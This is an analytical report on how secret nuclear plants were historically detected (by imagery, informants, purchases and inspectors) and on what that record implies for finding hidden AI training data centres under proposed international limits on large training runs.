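Israel began building a reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert, around 1958, with French help. *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015) traces the American discovery through declassified documents. In late July 1960, an employee of the American company that had installed Israel's small research reactor told the American embassy in Tel Aviv about a conversation with an Israeli oil executive. From it, the employee had gathered that French staff had been building a 60-megawatt power reactor near Beersheba for about two years. As of 2015, no earlier declassified American document mentioned Dimona.

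The inquiry that followed was slow. In September an Israeli official told the American ambassador, during a helicopter trip, that the construction site was a textile plant. Washington sent out its technical questions in October with only routine priority. Military attachés then photographed a reactor dome at the site. On 1 December Henry Gomberg, an American professor of nuclear engineering who had just visited Israel, told officials that the reactor could make weapons-grade plutonium and closely resembled a French reactor at Marcoule. A week later the intelligence agencies concluded that plutonium for weapons was at least one major purpose of the project. The French foreign minister admitted his country's part on 16 December, and Israel's prime minister acknowledged the reactor on 21 December, calling it peaceful.

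Photographs from the U-2 spy plane may have been the first sign of the site. Dino Brugioni, who worked at the CIA's photographic centre, recalled that analysts there judged the excavations a "probable" nuclear site in 1958, and that the centre's director showed the pictures to President Eisenhower, who did not react. The National Security Archive's collection of spy photographs, which draws on the historian Jeffrey Richelson's book *Spying on the Bomb*, states as fact that U-2 flights showed significant construction from early 1958. Cohen and Burr, also writing for the Archive, find the story persuasive but want government records to support it. The cue is therefore classed as human, but marked as uncertain.

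American officials had overlooked other clues. In April 1958 the head of Israel's atomic energy commission mentioned plans for an "experimental reactor", which analysts took to be the small American one. In June 1959 Norway told an American official that it was selling Israel heavy water, but a memorandum about the sale never got beyond the middle levels of two agencies. An official post-mortem concluded that the agencies could have understood Israel's intentions at least a year sooner.

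Finding Dimona did not settle whether Israel could extract the reactor's plutonium. Burr and Cohen (2024), in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, describe an American report of December 1960 that correctly said Dimona would include a reprocessing plant. All the later American reports they know of treated the question as open until the late 1960s.

The Kalahari site in South Africa is the clearest success for imagery. In August 1977 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev told President Carter that Soviet satellites had noticed preparations for a nuclear test there, according to the Wilson Center (2013). The United States quickly directed its own satellites at the area, and its analysts later agreed that the site was meant for nuclear testing. By this account, imagery revealed the site and its purpose, and convinced a government that had little reason to trust Moscow.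 However, the Soviet Union would probably also have credited its satellites if it had been protecting an agent in South Africa, so the first clue may not have come from imagery.

At Yongbyon, satellites found a new reactor at a site analysts were already watching. American satellites first photographed the area in 1965, the year the Soviet Union sold North Korea a small research reactor, and one series of satellites had photographed it 36 times by 1972. In 1980, according to the National Security Archive, a satellite detected the components of a reactor near a large hole. Imagery exposed the reactor, but finding one at a known nuclear centre is much easier than finding one elsewhere in the country. The reprocessing plant at Yongbyon has no separate row, which would count one closely watched complex twice. Inspectors contributed more there. As Baker notes, the IAEA's first inspections revealed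 that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared.

Ain Oussera, in Algeria, is a better test of satellite searches, because analysts apparently came across it during routine surveillance. China had agreed in 1983 to supply a reactor. American satellites detected the construction only months before the *Washington Times* reported it in April 1991 (Burr, 2007, *1991 Controversy over Algerian Nuclear Reactor Led Washington to Seek Chinese Assistance*).

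Analysts agreed that the building was for a reactor but disagreed about the reactor's purpose. Military intelligence officials told the newspaper that it was for weapons, and the article noted that the site had an anti-aircraft battery and no power lines. State Department analysts were not convinced, and later pointed out that the battery had been there only during the Gulf War. Algeria and China said the reactor's power was 10 to 15 megawatts, but the cooling towers looked large enough for 50. A 50-megawatt reactor could produce enough plutonium for at least one bomb a year. The declassified documents do not explain the size of the towers. Algeria acknowledged the reactor that April, and IAEA inspections began the next year.

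Documents could easily have exposed the facility before satellites did. In 1988 Richard Kennedy, the American ambassador for non-proliferation, received a letter and several documents about the deal. He passed them to the State Department's intelligence bureau, which mislaid them and found them in March 1991. Since nobody acted on the documents, this report credits imagery with the initial cue, though again with some uncertainty.

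### The twelve sites

Two other plants nearly qualified, but nobody has published how American intelligence first noticed Kangson in North Korea, and accounts of Taiwan's plutonium separation plant are too vague about when construction began and which clue came first. Including Taiwan's plant would probably have added one more case to those exposed by human sources.

| Site | Construction began | Cue | Location | Identification | Proof | Delay | Evidence |
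|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomsk, Soviet Union | 1949 | Human | Human | Sampling? | None | At most 8 years | Strong |
| Dimona, Israel | About 1958 | Human? | Human? | Human? | Owner | About 2 years | Medium |
| Kahuta, Pakistan | About 1976 | Purchases | Undisclosed | Purchases | None | About 2 years | Medium |
| Kalahari, South Africa | By 1977 | Imagery | Imagery | Imagery | Imagery? | Unknown | Medium |
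| Yongbyon reactor, North Korea | By 1980 | Imagery | Imagery | Imagery | Inspectors | Probably short | Medium |
| Tarmiya, Iraq | 1980s | Undisclosed | Imagery | Human | Inspectors | Unknown | Medium |
| Ain Oussera, Algeria | After 1983 | Imagery? | Imagery | Imagery | Owner | At most 8 years | Strong |
| Libya's centrifuge program | Unknown | Human | Owner | Purchases | Owner | Unknown | Medium |
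| Natanz, Iran | About 2000 | Human? | Imagery? | Imagery? | Inspectors | 1–2 years | Medium |
| Al-Kibar, Syria | About 2001 | Undisclosed | Imagery | Human | Inspectors | About 4 years | Medium |
| Fordow, Iran | 2002? | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Owner | At most 7 years | Weak |
| Yongbyon centrifuge hall | 2009 | Owner | Owner | Owner | Owner | At most 19 months | Medium |

The table could also list the U-2 photographs under identification for Tomsk, because the uranium on the fur hat was evidence only of the enrichment plant. Nobody has said what first made American analysts suspicious of the building at Tarmiya. The first sources on al-Kibar are secret too, although reports of a project in the region came before the satellite search. For al-Kibar, "Human" under identification refers to the handheld photographs.

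### Counting and recounting

The last column of the next table gives the range for imagery, from counting all the doubtful cells, including the undisclosed ones, against it to counting them all in its favour.

| Step | Imagery | Human sources | Purchases | Inspectors or sampling | Owner | Undisclosed or none | Range for imagery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2–7 |
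| Location | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5–9 |
| Identification | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3–6 |
| Proof | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0–1 |

The number of facilities for which imagery provided the cue ranges from two to seven, depending on how disputed cases are counted. It is seven if the U-2 found Dimona, if reconnaissance pictures started the inquiries into Tarmiya and Natanz, and if somebody noticed the tunnels at Fordow before learning what they were for. It falls to two if the mislaid papers count as the cue at Ain Oussera. Counted the same way, human sources range from two to eight. The main count puts human sources one case ahead of imagery, but crediting the U-2 with finding Dimona puts imagery ahead.

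The ranking for location changes less when cases are recoded. Imagery leads with six cases, and no recoding puts human sources ahead, though the two can tie at five each. This is expected, since the position in a photograph is more precise than the village name most witnesses provide.

Inspectors or the facility's owner provided the proof in nine cases. The definition of proof somewhat favours these sources, because it requires evidence that would persuade a sceptic.

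Neither heat nor krypton-85 is credited with exposing a facility. Sampling is credited with one, or two if the particles on Saddam Hussein's hostages really were the first hint about Tarmiya. The count for intercepted messages is also zero, which is very probably too low. According to the National Security Archive, American intelligence first detected Arzamas-16, the main Soviet laboratory for designing nuclear weapons, through intercepted communications. Intercepts may also account for some of the cases where the method is listed as undisclosed.

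In the main count, the three sites where imagery supplied the cue are two reactors and a test site. Imagery supplied it at none of the seven sites that enriched uranium or were meant to. If the three successes had fallen among the twelve sites at random, the chance of all three landing on the five other sites would be:

5/12 × 4/11 × 3/10 = 1/22, or about 4.5 per cent

The pattern fits the physical differences between the plants, since a centrifuge hall looks like many other buildings. But it largely disappears if the doubtful cells are counted in the way most favourable to imagery, because three of the four cases this adds are enrichment plants. A table this size is also likely to show some pattern by chance.

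### The margin of error

Even if every cell were certain, twelve cases would say little about the next one. Suppose that in the long run imagery supplies the cue for some fixed share of discoveries, and that the twelve are a random sample of them. A standard method, the Wilson interval, gives the range of shares that fit the sample reasonably well. With *p* as the observed share, *n* as the number of cases and *z* = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, the limits are:

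(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 3 cases out of 12, *p* is 0.25, and the formula gives:

(0.25 + 0.16 ± 0.29) ÷ 1.32 ≈ 0.09 to 0.53

The true share of cases in which imagery supplied the first clue could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 53 per cent. Leaving out the three undisclosed cases, which gives 3 out of 9, widens this interval to 12 to 65 per cent. The interval is 5 to 45 per cent for the lowest recount and 32 to 81 per cent for the highest.

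Narrowing the margin of error to about 10 percentage points either way would take roughly 70 cases, far more than the number of secret nuclear plants that are publicly known. The twelve cases are also not fully independent, because Iran and North Korea each account for two, North Korea helped Syria with al-Kibar, and A. Q. Khan's suppliers link Kahuta to Libya.

### Secrecy, survivors and confessions

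The interval accounts only for random sampling error, and the sample has worse problems. Governments protect their agents, so the table probably understates the role of human sources. Secrecy can also hide the role of imagery. When the United States declassified the pictures from one series of 1960s spy satellites in 2002, it held back those of Israel. Cohen and Burr report that more than a hundred American documents from 1960 and 1961 that might bear on Dimona were still classified in 2015.

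The table omits facilities that nobody has found. Baker argues that few of them probably belong to successful bomb programs, because a state that has the bomb usually wants others to know, for deterrence or prestige, and he adds that new leaders sometimes reveal their predecessors' secrets. But Israel and South Africa were slow to announce their weapons, and the argument hardly applies to a program that a state abandoned halfway or is still building. Small centrifuge plants are the facilities most likely to be missing, and they are also the hardest to find with photographs. If they are missing, the table overstates how well imagery exposes hidden facilities.

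Some sites became known in detail only because a government lost a war, fell or gave up its program. Iraq's defeat let inspectors into Tarmiya, and the calutrons there might have stayed secret for years if Iraq had not invaded Kuwait. Libya opened its own stores. These cases show what outsiders had missed, but only in states that happened to collapse or strike a deal, and nobody has had similar access in North Korea.

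The counts also reflect where governments put their effort. Bukharin writes that the United States came to rely more on satellites and other technical systems partly because Soviet counter-intelligence was effective. A country that could not get agents into closed cities would make more of its discoveries from the air.

Builders also adapt to avoid detection. In 1945 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet atomic project, urged his superiors to move the first plutonium complex to a lakeshore. The original site needed cooling towers, whose steam would have revealed the plant, especially in winter. Kurchatov answered the objection that the lake might guide enemy reconnaissance aircraft by pointing out that the region had many lakes of similar shape. If builders avoid the method they fear most, it will expose few facilities even when it works well, because it has already pushed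 them into more expensive hiding places.

Finally, a method's share of discoveries does not measure its chance of finding a given site. Satellites photographed both Fordow and the centrifuge hall at Yongbyon before outside researchers recognised either. To calculate a success rate, an analyst would need to know how many hidden plants satellites have photographed without anyone recognising them.

### Baker's count and the American record

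In a review of nuclear verification, Baker counts four states in which the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities: Syria, North Korea, Iran and Iraq. He finds that tips from national intelligence agencies were the main or only reason for the investigations in the first three. In Iraq, the agency was using special powers from the UN Security Council after the Gulf War. None of the four investigations started mainly from the agency's routine procedures.

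His result is compatible with the table because he records who told the inspectors, not whether the agencies that supplied the tips relied on satellites or spies. He would count a tip from an intelligence service the same way whether the service had seen a pit in a photograph or recruited an engineer.

Baker's sample is even smaller. Three out of four gives an interval of 30 to 95 per cent for the true share, and none out of four gives 0 to 49 per cent. His coding of Iran also relies on Jeffrey Lewis's argument that the Americans told the IAEA about Natanz before the NCRI's press conference, which is plausible but unproven. In Syria the tip about the reactor came only after Israel had bombed it. Baker notes that almost all his cases come from states without an Additional Protocol, so they are weak evidence of how the agency would do with its newer powers.

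His view that intelligence tips are irreplaceable has other support, since he found no expert who disputed it. The IAEA also missed weapons research in Yugoslavia and suspicious purchases by South Korea, though neither case involved a secret plant that inspectors later visited. The evidence that the IAEA depends on outside tips is therefore stronger than the evidence for any ranking of the methods that produced them.

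Imagery plays a larger part in the National Security Archive's collection because it is a collection of photographs. It shows how much analysts could learn once they had located a site. They estimated one reactor's capacity by comparing it with the American reactors at Hanford, and they used photographs of transformers to work out how much power Chinese plants used. The collection also records mistakes. American intelligence at first believed that a fuel plant at Baotou in China was making plutonium, and it significantly underestimated how much highly enriched uranium the plant at Lanzhou could produce for China's first bomb.

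Analysts can locate a plant without learning when it starts operating. Arms Control Wonk's *Historical Note on the Jinkouhe Gaseous Diffusion Plant* compares American forecasts for China's second gaseous diffusion plant with Chinese histories and a study of its workers' exposure to radiation. The plant began operating in 1970. In 1972 the Defense Intelligence Agency expected it to be fully operational by late 1974, and in 1974 a joint estimate by the American agencies moved the date to 1975. The last good picture available for both forecasts was taken in August 1968 and showed the foundations of the two main halls. The United States tried repeatedly to photograph the site by satellite over the next three years, but Jinkouhe lies in a gorge that is nearly always under cloud.

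## What a large hidden computing site would emit

All the facilities counted so far made material for bombs or tested bombs. Some researchers want governments to be able to find hidden computing sites as well. They propose international agreements to limit the training of large AI models, which involves running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips. A government that accepted such a limit would want some assurance that its rivals were not training forbidden models at undeclared sites.

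### How big a site would matter

Scher and colleagues propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that countries gather their AI chips into monitored data centres. They admit that it would be hard to give other countries justified confidence that nobody was running a secret project with undeclared chips. They think that sites with computing power equivalent to more than 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, are hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find sites equivalent to around 10,000.

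The size worth finding depends on the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare several proposals, which would forbid training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations. An H100 can do at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple calculations a second. If a training run achieves 40 per cent of that, a site with 10,000 chips manages:

10,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 8 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second

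It would reach the strictest limit in about 35 hours and the loosest in about four years. A site with 100,000 chips would reach the loosest limit in five months. A site with only 1,000 chips could break the strictest limit in two weeks, so inspectors enforcing that limit would have to worry about sites far smaller than those Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to find.

### Electricity and heat

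An H100 draws about one kilowatt, including its share of the server around it. Cooling and other overheads typically raise a data centre's total to about 1.3 times the power of its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). (Epoch AI is a research institute that maps large data centres.) For 100,000 chips, this gives:

100,000 × 1 kW × 1.3 = 130 MW

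xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis had 200,000 chips and a planned supply of 300 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip, so the estimate is about right. Nearly all of this electricity becomes heat, since a data centre makes no product that carries energy away.

The table compares this heat with that of a 25-megawatt reactor and with the 30 to 60 kilowatts of power that a modern centrifuge plant uses. Either facility could make about one bomb's worth of material a year.

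| H100 chips | Power drawn and heat released | Compared with the reactor | Compared with the centrifuge plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 5 times as much | 2,200–4,300 times as much |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | Half as much | 220–430 times as much |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | A twentieth as much | 22–43 times as much |

A computing site could have only between 23 and 46 chips if it were to draw as little power as the centrifuge plant. A large site's heat is also far more concentrated. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 chips fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, which gives 6,500 watts per square metre, compared with roughly 30 in a centrifuge hall.

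Landsat's thermal images might miss a site of 10,000 chips. They sometimes missed the older reactor at Yongbyon while it was running, and that reactor gives off about twice as much heat as the site would.

The power needed for a given amount of computing varies widely by chip. At Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, the computing equipment needs 0.84 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, calculated from Epoch AI's figures. Estimates in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* give about 2.1 kilowatts for a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that uses Chinese chips. A hidden site with the Huawei chips would therefore need two and a half times as much power for the same computing as one with Colossus 2's chips, and would be easier to find. As chips improve, the same amount of computing will give off less heat.

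### Cooling equipment

The owner has to move the heat out of the building. A site with 100,000 chips could remove it by warming river water by 10 °C, which would take about 3 cubic metres of water a second, five times the flow for the 25-megawatt reactor. It could evaporate water in cooling towers, using about 4,600 tonnes a day if evaporation carried away all the heat. Or its fans could blow about 7,000 cubic metres of air a second over hot coils, warming the air by 15 °C. All three methods need large equipment outside the building, although Syria buried most of its water pipes at al-Kibar.

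Koopmanschap and Barten describe how cooling equipment becomes more ordinary as the site shrinks. Tall, ground-level cooling towers are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts. Among American commercial buildings, 43 per cent of those larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower of some kind, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do. A row of big towers beside a building of 2,000 square metres would therefore look odd. A site with 1,000 chips would usually use an air-cooled chiller, a long box with fans also used by hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning.

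Some large data centres already lack the obvious signs, although nobody is trying to hide them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that Amazon's standard building has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as newer chips pack more power into the same space, but a state hiding a site could accept using its floor space less efficiently.

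### Power lines, generators and construction

A site drawing 130 megawatts from the grid needs a substation, where transformers reduce the voltage. American substations are usually open grey lots full of steel frames, which are easy to recognise from above. In China and the United Arab Emirates, they are often indoors.

A hidden site could instead generate its own electricity, which would keep it out of the power company's records. But if it used gas turbines that turned 40 per cent of the fuel's energy into electricity, a site that used 130 megawatts would release about 325 megawatts of heat in all, and it would need a steady supply of fuel. A state might do better to put the chips beside a large power station, which already has transformers and cooling towers. A coal-fired station producing 1,000 megawatts of electricity gives off well over 1,000 megawatts of waste heat, so another 130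 would be hard to notice.

Most large data centres also have rows of backup generators. A hidden site could do without them, because a training run that loses power can resume from its last saved copy.

Construction takes long enough for satellites to photograph it many times. The American sites that Epoch AI studied in 2025 took 1 to 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to a capacity of one gigawatt. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists the stages an analyst can follow, from clearing the land to installing the cooling equipment. It suggests that pictures of the foundations may show how many rows of computers the owner plans to install. These pictures would have to be taken before the roof went on, as the useful image of Natanz was.

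The Federation used this approach at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where the developer Khazna was building a 100-megawatt data centre. On 21 April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows that workers had not finished the foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but its original plan to open by the third quarter of 2025 was clearly too optimistic.

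The Federation counted gas turbines at Colossus. Aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025, when xAI had permits for 15. xAI began removing some after complaints, and a satellite image from October shows 12. The Federation also correctly inferred that a third substation would supply about 150 megawatts, because it was roughly the same size as another whose capacity the local power company had published. Analysts looking at a secret site would have no such published figure.

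### Counting fans

Epoch AI estimates a data centre's power mainly from its cooling equipment. Analysts identify the type of equipment in sharp satellite images, count the units and fans, and measure the fans' diameters. A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of products then estimates how much heat the equipment can remove. The analysts divide this figure by an allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies to estimate the power of the computers alone.

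One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit gives the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, and at the industry's standard rate of 3 gallons a minute for each 4,396 watts, this comes to:

144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW

Analysts should not usually expect a match this close. Product specifications suggest that the true capacity could be half or twice the model's figure, depending on how the owner runs the equipment. When Epoch AI compared the model with other evidence, such as the number of chips, the model's estimates were 77 to 118 per cent of the reference values. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit these values, so it would probably be less accurate at an unfamiliar site than this range suggests. After further analysis, Epoch AI puts 80 per cent of its estimates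 of computing power consumption within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin for cooling towers, and the model returned 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

At known sites, analysts can catch such mistakes by comparing several sources. Developers in the United States normally need air-quality permits that list the number and size of their diesel generators, and companies also publish figures. Epoch AI had six estimates, between 139 and 190 megawatts, for each building at a data centre in Abilene, Texas, that serves OpenAI, and settled on 147. A secret site would have no public permits or press releases, so analysts would have to rely much more on the fans.

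Even an accurate power estimate leaves the number of calculations uncertain. A hundred megawatts of computing equipment would provide about 118,000 H100-equivalents if it used the chips in Colossus 2, but only about 48,000 if it used those at the Huawei site.

### What Epoch's map covers

Press reports disagree about how complete Epoch AI's map is. TechSpot reported that a "hidden subset" of obscure sites missing from the map held roughly 15 per cent of the AI computing power that chip makers had delivered worldwide. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying that the sites on the map account for 15 per cent.

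404 Media is right that the map left out about 85 per cent of the computing capacity delivered, not 15. In November 2025, Epoch AI wrote that the 13 American sites it then tracked held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered.

The map has grown considerably since. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts its coverage in September 2026 at 44 per cent of global AI computing power, across 86 sites. The latest estimate, for 6 November 2026, is 45 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 78 per cent. By the end of November, the map had 99 sites. Most of the computing power missing from it is probably in data centres that nobody has tried to conceal, since Epoch AI began with the largest American sites and has gradually added smaller and foreign ones.

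### Finding a site from scratch

Epoch AI usually learns about a site from news reports, company announcements or other databases before it looks at any images. It first learned of Amazon data centres in Mississippi from The New York Times. Its analysts knew only that some were in Madison County, but they found a large area of newly cleared land there in satellite images and recognised the building design from an Amazon site in Indiana. They have also found sites by accident, such as Amazon and Microsoft data centres they came across while looking for a Meta one in an Ohio business park.

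The Federation concludes that ordinary satellite images are good for following construction but "not well suited for identifying data centers from scratch". But Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts. They rely on a test by Joshua Clymer, who wrote a program to recognise data centres in images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below that size.

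The two views are easier to reconcile if the program's test was to recognise a data centre in a picture, which is much easier than searching a country for one. Four misses are also too few to show that small sites are undetectable. By the Wilson method, they are compatible with a true detection rate of up to 49 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their 10,000-chip figure comes from this single analysis and assumes that nobody is hiding the site. They do not rule out that a state trying to hide a site could conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents.

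### Thermal images of data centres

Thermal images should show whether a data centre is running, which ordinary photographs rarely do. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones, but drones need access to the airspace above the site. The Federation leaves thermal imaging from satellites to future research.

The best-known satellite example comes from SatVu, a company that sells such images. In December 2025 it released a picture of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* says the company's first satellite took the picture before its camera failed. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* gives the site's power consumption as 700 megawatts. SatVu claims its thermal data shows activity "exactly as it happens", although this picture was about two years old when released. A single image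 of an enormous site at a known address is a weak test. A better test would compare images of many data centres, including idle ones, with their electricity meter readings, much as Beyond Parallel tested Landsat images at Yongbyon.

A larger study, *The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues, 2026), used satellites to measure land surface temperature around data centres. Fortune (2026) reports that it covered more than 6,000 sites and found average warming of about 2 °C, with effects up to 10 kilometres away. The study had not been peer reviewed, and the blogger Masley argues that its method does not support its claims.

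Arithmetic supports his doubts. If a 100-megawatt data centre spread its heat evenly over a circle with a radius of 10 kilometres, each square metre would receive about 0.3 watts, compared with up to 1,000 from the midday sun. Warming over such an area more likely comes from builders replacing fields with roofs, roads and car parks, which they would also do around a warehouse. The result is therefore poor evidence that satellites could find a data centre by its heat.

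### Lawful lookalikes

Anyone searching for a hidden site would also have to distinguish it from many lawful ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, with 70 per cent confidence, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The number above one megawatt, roughly the size of a 1,000-chip site, must lie in between. The researchers who made the estimate thought it probably undercounted larger sites, because they lacked data on many Chinese and company-owned ones. The estimate is also out of date, since nearly all the sites on Epoch AI's map began operating in 2024 or later or are still under construction.

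Suppose analysts could find every data centre above 10 megawatts, and exactly one was an undeclared AI site. By the 2023 count, any data centre they picked would have at most a 0.3 per cent chance of being that site. An agreement requiring owners to declare all their large data centres would help considerably, because analysts could then exclude the declared ones and inspectors could visit the rest. A few hundred visits would be feasible, but checking up to 30,000 small sites would be much harder.

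Some other customers also use electricity as steadily as data centres do. Most offices and shops use much less power at night, but smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants run around the clock. At the scale of one megawatt, so do large hospitals and cold stores. Electricity records might still help to find a site that looked like an ordinary warehouse from above, if the power company cooperated.

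Bitcoin mines are the closest match to a large hidden computing site, because they too are full of computers that run day and night. American officials have identified 137 of them, with a combined capacity of about 10,275 megawatts, or an average of 75 megawatts each. If a state replaced some of the machines in a declared mine with AI chips, the same substation could supply them, and the change would probably not show up on the electricity meter or in satellite images.

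## How far the nuclear record carries over to hidden computation

People who want to limit AI training often take nuclear inspection as their model. Baker quotes the view that intelligence services would probably detect the construction of any significant undeclared nuclear plant. That view applies to hidden data centres only to the extent that they resemble hidden nuclear plants. A state that put AI chips in a declared bitcoin mine would be using much the same cover as Iraq, which developed its calutrons in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha while IAEA inspectors regularly visited two reactors nearby.

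### Construction time and staff

A large hidden data centre most resembles a covert nuclear site while it is being built. Like a reactor, a hall for 100,000 chips needs a substation, heavy cooling equipment and many months of work in the open. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) conclude in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that even a data centre on the seabed would be easier to detect during construction than in operation.

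Intelligence services had more time to find nuclear sites, however. Foreign governments took about two years to suspect Dimona and Kahuta, about four to suspect al-Kibar and up to seven to suspect Fordow. The American data centres that Epoch AI studied reached one gigawatt within 1 to 3.6 years, and a site an eighth of that size would probably take less. With 100,000 chips, a state could then exceed even the loosest proposed training limit in five months. If intelligence services took as long as they did with nuclear sites, they would often find the data centre after the state had trained the forbidden model.

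Late detection would also be less useful against a hidden training run than against a covert nuclear program. A government can seize plutonium or bomb the reactor that makes it, but a trained model is a set of files that its owner can copy. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that a system that detects a run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

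A secret computing project would also depend on people who might talk. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* relies on interviews with AI researchers, data-centre operators, cooling technicians and hardware sellers, and on some staff fearing the technology enough to report the project. Chang Hsien-yi, the CIA's informant in Taiwan, is a fair precedent because he had come to oppose the nuclear program he worked on.

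These people would know different things, though. A cooling technician knows where the building is and roughly how much heat it gives off, but probably not what the chips are computing. A researcher knows the purpose of the model but may work remotely and never see the building. Soviet officials had to work hard to keep plant workers this ignorant, but in a computing project the ordinary division of work keeps staff apart in this way. The project also needs far fewer people than the 27,000 in Iraq's weapons program, so a small, carefully chosen staff may keep the secret for the few months that a training run takes.

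### Forbidden work in a permitted building

Dual use is not new, since the same centrifuges at Natanz could have made either reactor fuel or bomb material. But inspectors at an enrichment plant can measure how enriched the uranium is. A data centre can train a forbidden model one day and answer customers' questions the next, and because neither job changes the chips, inspecting them would not show which job they had done.

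Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, borrows a comparison from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Missile silos are large, fixed and have only one use, so satellites can count them. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and to find out which, an inspector must enter a factory full of commercial secrets. Daley places large computing sites between the two. They are as conspicuous as silos, but a monitor checking what they do may need to know how the owner connects the chips, how heavily the chips are used and what program they run. A rival could use the same information to learn how a leading AI laboratory works and how much computing the country could mobilise in a crisis.

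A state might cheat inside a declared data centre instead of building a hidden one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates the task of accounting for all the work done in known data centres from that of establishing that no hidden ones exist. Baker's earlier review of nuclear safeguards found that no state had attempted to divert a significant quantity of material from a plant under comprehensive safeguards, although Iraq and Yugoslavia had planned to. States that wanted bombs mostly built secret plants, probably in part because inspectors watched the declared ones closely. The devices needed to monitor declared chips as closely are mostly unbuilt or untested, and Baker and colleagues expect them to remain open to circumvention until much more research is done. Until then, declared data centres may be the better place to cheat, and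 the nuclear record of hidden plants offers little guidance on detecting that.

Computing is also easier to divide among sites than uranium enrichment, which would require moving uranium between them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a run on 100,000 chips spread over 20 networked data centres with 5,000 each. Each centre would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as some 5,500 American homes. Scher and Thiergart think a government would gladly pay for this arrangement even if it cost 30 per cent more than a single site.

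Splitting has a disadvantage that they do not discuss. Twenty sites give searchers twenty chances. If each site independently has only a 5 per cent chance of discovery, the chance that searchers find at least one is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The sites would not be fully independent, because the same officials would hide them all in similar ways. But one discovery could lead to the others through their network connections, suppliers and shared staff.

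The number of chips needed for a dangerous AI project also falls over time, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will be about as useful to a bomb-maker in ten years as they are today. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better training methods cut the computing needed for a given level of AI ability to about a third each year. At that rate, a task that takes 100,000 chips now would take 10,000 in a little over two years, and better chips would shorten the time further. A search method that finds this year's dangerous sites could therefore miss the smaller ones of two years later, even if the cheating state did nothing new to hide them. This is why the draft treaty would restrict research on training methods as well as training itself.

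### From the first clue to proof

In the nuclear cases, different methods often supplied the cue, the location, the identification and the proof. Uncovering a hidden computing site would probably take a mixture of methods too.

Chip records could prompt a search. If a manufacturer has sold a country 50,000 more chips than the country declares in its data centres, there is reason to look for them before anyone has seen a building. An informant or an intercepted message could also start the search. Satellite images could too, if analysts regularly check new construction across the whole country, but most private discoveries of data centres so far began with a news report or a company announcement.

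Once analysts have a region to search, satellite images are the obvious way to find a hidden computing site. They work best for a big site, which has a substation and cooling towers. The cooling equipment at a site of 1,000 chips would look like a hotel's, so analysts would probably need an address from a delivery note or a technician.

Identification is harder. Images may show that a large building is a data centre, and its heat may show that it is running, but ordinary servers need power and cooling too. The messages that chips exchange during training stay on the building's internal network, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, so an eavesdropper outside would learn little from them. Vibration or sound sensors might confirm that machinery is running underground, but somebody has to place them nearby, so they are useless for searching a country. Only the researchers, their documents or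 access to the chips would be likely to show that the work was forbidden.

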